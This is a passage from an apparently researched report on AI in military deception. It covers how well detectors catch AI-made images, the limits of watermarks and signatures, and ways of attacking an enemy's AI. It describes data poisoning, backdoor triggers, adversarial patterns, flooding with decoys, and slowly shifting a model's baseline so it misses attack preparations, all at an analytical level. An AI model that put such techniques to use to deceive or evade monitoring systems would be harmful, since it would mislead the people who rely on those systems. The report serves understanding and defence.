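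Detectors for ordinary pictures are also less accurate on images from new generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free was right about 99% of the time on older versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, but only 72% of the time on OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.

### Pictures from the internet

People have often compressed, cropped or screenshotted a fake by the time it reaches an analyst. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and left such damage intact. They added 638 real photographs of similar subjects and tested 24 systems. The table gives the average for each type.

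| Type of system | Fakes caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors | 28% | 12% |
| Six models that combine images and language, built for forensic work | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models | 52% | 6% |

The general-purpose models could also use knowledge of events. When the team showed them a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, one model correctly rejected it, partly because the sign had survived the real wildfire. Such knowledge helps little with an attack that happened an hour ago. The models also used clues around the picture. When the team cropped posts down to the picture itself, the share of fakes that Gemini 3.8 Flash caught fell from 78% to 60%.

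The set contains only fakes that someone had already exposed, so it cannot show how the systems would do on fakes that nobody has noticed.

Detectors can also mistake real phone photographs for fakes. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested eleven published detectors, plus their own variant of one of them, on about 9,000 such photographs. They set each threshold so that the detector missed fakes as often as it wrongly flagged real pictures. Several detectors wrongly flagged at most 11% of the phone photographs when thresholds were set on older fakes, but 17–91% when thresholds were set on modern fakes.

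The second set of thresholds was bound to cause many false alarms, because the detectors could barely tell modern fakes from real pictures. A more useful result is that no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes in the modern test set when the researchers allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes the competition that supplied this set, which used images from 42 generators and applied 36 kinds of alteration, such as compression and blurring.

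Newer detectors may do better. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents a detector trained on images from a single generator. It was 95–98% accurate on several collections of online images, where most rivals scored 46–75%. But high scores on existing collections do not always carry over to new ones. One of Yu and colleagues' detectors averaged 95% on eight other test sets but scored 61% on their own test set.

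### One fake in a thousand

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an intelligence agency checks 100,000 images, 100 of them fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. The detector catches 95 fakes, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 real images. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula:

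share of alarms that are right = p × t / [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of images that are fake, t is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of real images that it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to this example and to two of the systems tested above.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Right alarms if 1 in 1,000 is fake | Right alarms if 1 in 100 is fake | Right alarms if half are fake |
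|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 5% | 2% | 16% | 95% |
| DINOv3-sup on unfamiliar satellite images | 72% | 7% | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on online images | 60% | 1.6% | 4% | 28% | 97% |

The 5% false-alarm rate in the example is better than many detectors achieve. In *REALIS* (2026), detectors wrongly flagged 16% of real images on average, with rates ranging from under 1% to 59%.

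An automated system that discarded every flagged image in the example would lose about 53 real pictures for each fake it removed, and one of those real pictures might be the only evidence of an attack. If analysts instead spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need 170 hours. An alarm is much more useful when an investigator already has a reason to doubt a picture, because the share of fakes among such pictures is far higher.

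Adding a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the two detectors' errors were independent, alarms from both would raise the probability of a fake from 2% to about 27%. But four of the five detectors in the GDD test raised more false alarms on one collection of real images than on the other two combined, which suggests that their errors are not independent. Combining detectors can also make results worse, as in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, where a combined system had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of a single detector. If one image in 100 were fake, 13% of the combined system's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

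All these figures assume that nobody has altered the images to fool the detector. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the company's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on that assumption, if the generator is also known. In one Microsoft experiment, attacks on a detector succeeded 41% of the time, and 2% of the time after the detector had extra training on such attacks. The report also warns that people will trust a good detector more, so its rare misses could do the most damage.

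### SynthID

A watermark is easier to find than accidental traces because the maker of the image put it there on purpose. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark Google uses. After an AI model produces an image, a neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to see. A second network looks for those changes and can read a short hidden message from them. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

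When the team compared SynthID with other watermarks, they allowed false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. At that rate, if one image in 1,000 carried the mark and the software found nearly all the marked images, about half of its alarms would be correct.

Google's SynthID tool helped to expose the false picture of a radar "in Qatar". Summers (2026) reports in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* that the tool found a mark showing that "all or part" of the picture came from Google AI. It also found a mark in a picture that supposedly showed the body of Iran's supreme leader under rubble.

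Google relied on the same mark to defend its image generator in Google Earth, saying that anyone unsure about a picture could ask the Gemini app or use Google Lens. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Korda says researchers quickly disproved this, and links to a post by Tal Hagin. The security company Malwarebytes (2026) adds that researchers reported Gemini could not reliably identify images that had the mark.

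Neither account gives the number of images the researchers tried or explains whether the mark was damaged, the software missed it, or the chatbot answered wrongly for some other reason. The reports are therefore evidence that the public check was unreliable, but not necessarily that the watermark was. This distinction would not have helped a user who got the wrong answer. Korda also objects that casual viewers will not bother to check.

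Finding the mark is good evidence that Google's AI was involved. Its absence proves little, because the picture may come from a generator that adds no mark, or later changes may have removed the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, and Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers, including states, to defeat any such method.

The mark left by an AI tool can also make a real photograph look fake. Young and colleagues describe someone using an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph, which the tool then marks. A simple checker reports the photograph as AI-made, and that result could help a government dismiss real evidence. The researchers recommend showing viewers which part of the picture changed.

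### What a signature proves

The main standard for proving an image's origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded in 2021. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash of the picture, a code that changes if any part of the file does. It stores the hash in a record, along with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a secret key. An editing program can add its changes to the record and sign the new version. To check a picture, software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record and confirms that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

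A valid signature proves who signed the record and that the picture has not changed since, but not that the picture shows what it seems to show. A signed photograph of an inflatable launcher is authentic, but an analyst or a recognition model may still mistake the launcher for a real one.

The signature also doesn't cover the post a picture appears in. The "before" picture in the Tehran Times post was a real image of Bahrain with a caption that placed it in Qatar. A signed record of its coordinates would have revealed the mistake, but only to readers who opened the record.

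If a company signs a satellite image only when it enters the archive, the signature can't show whether the data was faked on the radio link from the satellite. False data like that in the *Firefly* experiment on NASA's fire map would then receive a valid signature. Signing the image on board the satellite would prevent this, but a false star tracker reading could still put the wrong coordinates into the signed record. Software on the ground also corrects and crops the image, so the record would need an entry for each of those steps.

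Young and colleagues find that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to make it sign false claims. This is a serious limit in war, since cameras near the front are often offline and the enemy may capture them. Young and colleagues recommend building a protected area into the hardware to hold the key and do the signing. The newest version of the standard lets a certificate record how secure the signing device was, so a checker can treat signatures from less secure devices with more caution.

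Websites also often strip these records from pictures. One remedy is a watermark that points to a stored copy of the record. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from signatures, watermarks and *fingerprints*, which are codes for finding similar images. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those required the picture's hash to match the record. An investigator might trace a compressed copy from social media to the signed original, but could not verify the copy itself with high confidence, because compression changes the hash.

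### Who signs images

By January 2026, phones and cameras with C2PA signing included Google's Pixel 10, the Nikon Z6 III, the Leica M11-P and Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates supporting the standard's labels. That figure does not show how many sign the images they publish, and Young and colleagues expect most files to lack a signature for now. A California law will require camera and phone makers to offer a record of origin on devices made for sale there from 2028.

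In discussing the picture of the base in Bahrain, neither DW nor Summers mentions a signature on the genuine pictures of the damage that Reuters and The New York Times published. The satellite companies may have signed the images they delivered to customers, but the fact-checkers relied on other evidence.

Signatures could become more valuable as fakes improve. In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, expects governments to claim more often that real satellite images are fake. Young and colleagues think a signature on the original is the only dependable answer to such a claim. But they worry that people will distrust unsigned pictures, including genuine ones that witnesses to atrocities took with cameras that cannot add signatures.

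### Comparison with other records

Fact-checkers can often expose a fake without a signature or a watermark. Summers compared the false radar picture with its original on Google Maps and found extra buildings at the top and bottom. Details of the damage also differed from those in real satellite images taken after the attack.

This method needs a trustworthy reference. NPR reports that Google Earth's images, though not always recent, help investigators interpret newer satellite images and photographs taken on the ground.

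The records also have to be independent, so two newspapers' copies of the same Planet Labs image count as one record. An image from another company's satellite is better, and a radar image may be better still because an error in a camera image would not affect it. A good decoy could look real in both camera and radar images, although a series of images over several weeks might show that it never moves.

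Comparing images takes time even when the reference images already exist, and waiting for a new satellite image adds to the delay. Summers published the result on 3 March, three days after the war began. That was quick for such careful work, but Godin points out that misinformation spreads further and faster than corrections.

A newspaper can hold a story until an image is checked, but a commander with a few minutes to decide on a strike usually cannot wait. An army has to settle in advance which sources it will accept for such decisions and how much confirmation it needs.

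## In what ways do the attacks copy the technologies they target?

A digital signature protects an image because a forger lacks the secret key. Many signals that AI systems use have no such protection, so an attacker can deceive a sensor by reproducing the signals it is designed to receive. Chinese military writers propose a broader kind of copying, in which an army lists the parts of an enemy's AI and prepares an attack on each.

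### Data, algorithms and computing power

In February 2020, an article in PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), urged the PLA to build superiority in data, computing power and algorithms. It said that war now has people "in the loop", but that future war will have data in the loop and begin as a contest for control of that data. That May, another article in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to poisoned data.

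Five years later, Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie treated the same three parts as targets in *Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare*, a PLA Daily article of 20 May 2025. According to Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, Kang and Li expect opponents such as the United States to rely heavily on AI and call for ways to disrupt those opponents' algorithms and decisions. Defense One reports the article's central claim, that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to hit all three parts at once. The table sorts the techniques in this report by those three parts.

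| Part of the AI | Attacks in the Chinese scheme | Techniques that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | junk data, false sensor readings, corrupted training examples, imitation signatures | navigation spoofing and jamming, sensor attacks, decoys, falsified satellite images, deepfakes, data poisoning |
| Algorithms | inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses or send it on fruitless searches | evasion, backdoor triggers |
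| Computing power | physical and cyber strikes on data centres and links, floods of signals that tie up processors | mass false signals, badly formed data that crashes software |

Several techniques belong in more than one row. An adversarial pattern on a truck reaches the model as data but works by exploiting the algorithm. A backdoor starts as poisoned data and becomes a fault in the model. Chinese writers do not sort the techniques consistently. Defense One uses "soft-kill" for attacks that overwhelm computers, but cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that also counts data pollution and backdoors as soft-kill.

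A flood of false signals blurs the division most. Suppose a computer needs 2.2 seconds to examine each possible target, so it can handle about 27 a minute. It can keep up with twenty real targets a minute, but if ten false ones a minute arrive as well, the backlog grows by almost three a minute. After half an hour, each new item waits three minutes, during which a truck travelling at 40 km/h moves 2 km. The delay affects every genuine sighting, even if the model correctly rejects all the false ones. Plain radio noise has this effect only on software that tries to analyse it, whereas a jammed GNSS receiver loses its data.

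The Chinese scheme has no row for people, although a flood of decoys can exhaust them too. In a scenario by Zhang and colleagues at RAND, AI searches the sensor feeds and people review whatever it detects. Suppose there are 50 real detections a day and the reviewers can check 100. If decoys add 450 false detections and the reviewers pick at random, they will see only ten of the real ones on average. The RAND team expected such a flood to waste the defenders' time until they had to ignore the AI, but left it to others to test this.

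Attacking all three parts together makes some sense, because checking data takes computing power. For example, the detector for self-driving cars that compares manoeuvres runs its AI model only 14% of the time to save computing power. An overloaded processor might have to drop such checks just as false data arrives. This is an inference, and no published test has measured the combined effect.

The articles are also better evidence of what Chinese officers are thinking than of what their units can do. The two from 2020 appeared on a page called "Military Forum", where writers argue for ideas. Morris and colleagues find that PLA writers openly discuss their army's problems, including incompatible hardware and software, and officers who prefer intuition to data.

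Other countries have produced very similar plans. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article published two months before Kang and Li's, proposes polluting China's language models and using radio-frequency weapons against the hardware that runs its AI. It also proposes exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders, so people are targets too. Its remaining proposal uses *Conway's law*, the observation that organisations tend to build systems that mirror their internal divisions. Someone who knows which Chinese institutions communicate badly might guess where their software is poorly integrated.

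Taiwan has a more immediate reason to plan such attacks. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, Chang Chih-wei (張志威) warns that China's AI decision systems can fill gaps in their picture of the battlefield and so find forces Taiwan has hidden. Chang recommends using data pollution and tactical deception to defeat these systems.

In *AI Warfare*, Wang, Makanju and Shao analyse vulnerabilities by layer of the AI ecosystem, including infrastructure and algorithms. Such lists are similar because anyone who divides a system into parts will find a way to attack each one. They help planners avoid overlooking something, but they don't show which attack takes the fewest resources or is most likely to work. Posting a false video takes minutes, while striking a data centre may require a missile that can reach it.

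### Reproducing what a sensor expects

A sensor identifies a genuine signal by a few properties, so an attacker's device has to reproduce only those.

| Target | What the attacker reproduces | What the copy usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | a satellite's public code and message | arrival from many directions, or a secret code |
| LiDAR | a laser pulse at the right moment | the random timing and strength of the sensor's own pulses |
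| Radar | the radar's own waveform | a position that agrees with a second radar elsewhere |
| AIS display | a correctly formatted message from a ship | an echo on the ship's radar |
| Detector of AI-made images | the texture and noise of a photograph | a camera's signature, or agreement with other pictures |

A simple formula shows why this works. If genuine and counterfeit signals are equally common, the chance that a signal with a measured property x is genuine is:

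chance genuine = g(x) / [g(x) + c(x)]

Here g(x) and c(x) are the shares of genuine and counterfeit signals, respectively, that have that property. Suppose a certain texture appears in 8% of real images and 2% of generated ones. An image with that texture has an 80% chance of being real. Training a generator against a detector, as Zhao's team did to make its fake satellite images, removes such differences. Once the texture appears in 8% of generated images too, the chance falls to 50%, and the detector can do no better than guess.

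A better detector can therefore help to train a better generator, though an army may want both anyway. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found PLA procurement requests for technology to generate deepfakes and to detect them.

### Open standards and cheap parts

Spoofer makers can work from the same public specification as GPS receiver makers. A secret civilian signal would have been harder to imitate but had far fewer users. Hobbyists and attackers can also use the same cheap radio equipment.

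Defenders benefit from openness too. Researchers can study a published signal without permission, as the Texas team did when it built its spoofer. Mass production has also put inertial sensors, Wi-Fi and mobile reception into phones, which can use them to check their satellite position. Galileo's signal is public, but its signed messages make it hard to forge.

Test equipment is especially easy to use for both attack and defence. Defense One describes simulators from the Chinese company Chengdu M&S Electronics that replay hostile radar and communications signals to confuse receivers. An army could use the same recordings to train its own operators. RealAI, another Chinese company, sells software that automatically builds test cases to fool a model. Defense One points out that such tools, though sold for defence, also let users practise attacking an opponent's algorithms.

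### Where the copying stops

A LiDAR spoofer copies the LiDAR's own light, but decoys do not fit this pattern well, since an inflatable howitzer copies a weapon rather than the sensor it is meant to fool. Plain jamming and missile strikes on data centres copy nothing. An adversarial pattern need not resemble a vehicle or anything in the camera, although an attacker may have to build a copy of the enemy's model to design it. The RAND team found that the less an attacker knows about that model, the more work it takes to collect and label training data for the copy.

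The exceptions need different defences. A secret key prevents a forger from imitating a satellite, but it cannot restore a signal lost in noise or expose a decoy.

Keys also fail against an attacker who relays a signal instead of forging it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND mention one example, *digital radio frequency memory*, which records a radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the radar chose the pulse. Against an imaging radar, though, the equipment must track the sensor very accurately.

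Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese media, reports that a *People's Daily* article from January 2026 recommended frequency hopping, among other defences against AI-powered electronic warfare. In *frequency hopping*, a transmitter and receiver keep changing channel in an order only they know. With 100 channels, an imitator who guesses will be right about 1% of the time. A fast repeater avoids guessing by copying each transmission as it arrives, but its copy is late and usually comes from the wrong direction.

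An independent sensor also makes both kinds of attack harder, because an attacker who reproduces a radar echo perfectly must still fool the camera. The RAND team's scrambled images work more like a secret key, because the attacker does not know how the defender rearranges the pixels, but the loss of normal accuracy is a serious drawback.

### Lessons from wartime radar

In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped clouds of foil strips, code-named *Window*. The strips were about half the wavelength of an important German radar, so they reflected its signals strongly and filled the operators' screens with false echoes. Both sides already knew the trick and had delayed using it, partly because each feared the other would copy it.

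Zhang and colleagues use the electronic warfare of the Second World War as a guide to fragile military AI. Each side kept defeating the other's radio and radar equipment, so an army gained an advantage by quickly noticing that a device no longer worked and replacing it. For AI, they estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, training people takes weeks, and distributing new software takes hours. The time needed to notice an attack varies widely, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical warnings.

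More spot checks could therefore save more time than faster updates. Suppose a new paint pattern hides vehicles from a model, and reviewers check a random 1% of the pictures the model has passed over. The model would have to pass over about 299 pictures of painted vehicles before reviewers had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At ten such pictures a day, that takes a month. Checking 2% would cut it to about 15 days. This assumes that a reviewer recognises the vehicle at once, as most people would if it had bright white stripes.

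The comparison has limits. Radar operators could see the mess that Window produced, while a model that misses a truck gives no warning. A faulty AI may also be harder to withdraw than a faulty radio, because people could not watch all the video the AI had been processing. Software is also only part of many systems. When Russia's improved antennas defeated Ukraine's Lima, Lima's engineers needed three months to respond, much longer than the RAND estimate for a fix.

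A former head of digital transformation at the CIA argues in The Cipher Brief that attackers have the advantage because they need only one vulnerability, while defenders must protect against every possible attack. The article quotes researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who wrote in 2024 that available defences "lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks".

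That fairly describes software exposed to the internet, but on a battlefield an attacker has to find a flaw and then make the false data work despite distance, movement, sensor fusion and perhaps human review. Distance alone defeated RAND's printed patches. Both sides also have this vulnerability. In Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nick Wager of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency calls autonomy an Achilles' heel but sees "as much opportunity as that is vulnerability".

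### Making an enemy distrust its AI

Jacob Simpson argued in The Forge in 2020 that counter-AI should above all make the enemy lose trust in its own system. He had in mind a *sensing grid*, in which separate models analyse images, text and signals, and another combines their results into one picture. Further models then predict an opponent's next move and recommend a response. An error at one stage carries through to the next.

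Simpson thinks the weakest stage is the one that defines what counts as normal. If the model treats a rise in transport flights as a warning sign, an opponent who knows the threshold can stay below it. Suppose the model's baseline is 20 flights a day and it raises an alarm above 29. An air force could fly 28 without triggering the alarm. If the model keeps learning, the air force could also add one daily flight each week until 40 a day counted as normal, which would hide preparations for an attack.

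Attackers can also target the training data. No real data exists for a future war, so developers have to simulate it from their beliefs about the enemy. An enemy that shapes those beliefs through ordinary deception can get the developers to poison their own data. Simpson expects this advantage to fade once fighting starts and the system learns from its mistakes.

The loss of trust could last longer. Simpson argues that one successful deception might permanently damage commanders' trust in the AI's predictions. They would second-guess its advice, lose the speed they bought it for and eventually use it less. He offers reasoning for this but no case or experiment, and "permanently" is a strong claim because nobody has measured the effect.

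Distrust can also make people check more carefully, which helps if the system has become less reliable. In a hypothetical example, a strike on a real target earns one point, a strike on a decoy loses one, and a check that always gives the right answer subtracts a tenth of a point for the time it takes. The table shows the average result per alert before and after an enemy's decoys reduce the share of correct alerts from 90% to 70%.

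| Commander's response | 90% of alerts correct | 70% of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alert | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Checks every alert first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ignores the system | 0 | 0 |

Checking alerts recovers half the points a commander would lose to the decoys by continuing to trust every alert. Ignoring the system loses far more points than the decoys do, so Simpson is right that an attacker would prefer the commander to ignore it. His concern about speed also matters, because if targets move so quickly that a check subtracts half a point, checking yields only 0.2 and acting on every alert is better. But if a wrong strike would hit a school and subtract five points instead of one, acting on every alert yields −0.8, which is worse than ignoring the system.

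Training can influence which response commanders choose. Zhang and colleagues at RAND suggest that an army may be able to deal with distrust by changing its tactics and procedures. Chinese writers worry more about too much trust. According to Defense One, PLA Daily warned in April 2025 that commanders could come to depend on technology, and recommended adding deception to simulations so that commanders learn when to overrule the AI. Related proposals for war games would let instructors see when an officer overrode a wrong algorithm and ask why. Neither Defense One nor the RAND team reports whether such training works.

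An attacker also has to choose between causing distrust and keeping a useful deception secret. Commanders lose trust only after they discover something has fooled their system, and their engineers can then start to fix it. A pattern that reliably hides missile launchers is probably more useful while the enemy still believes its AI can find them.
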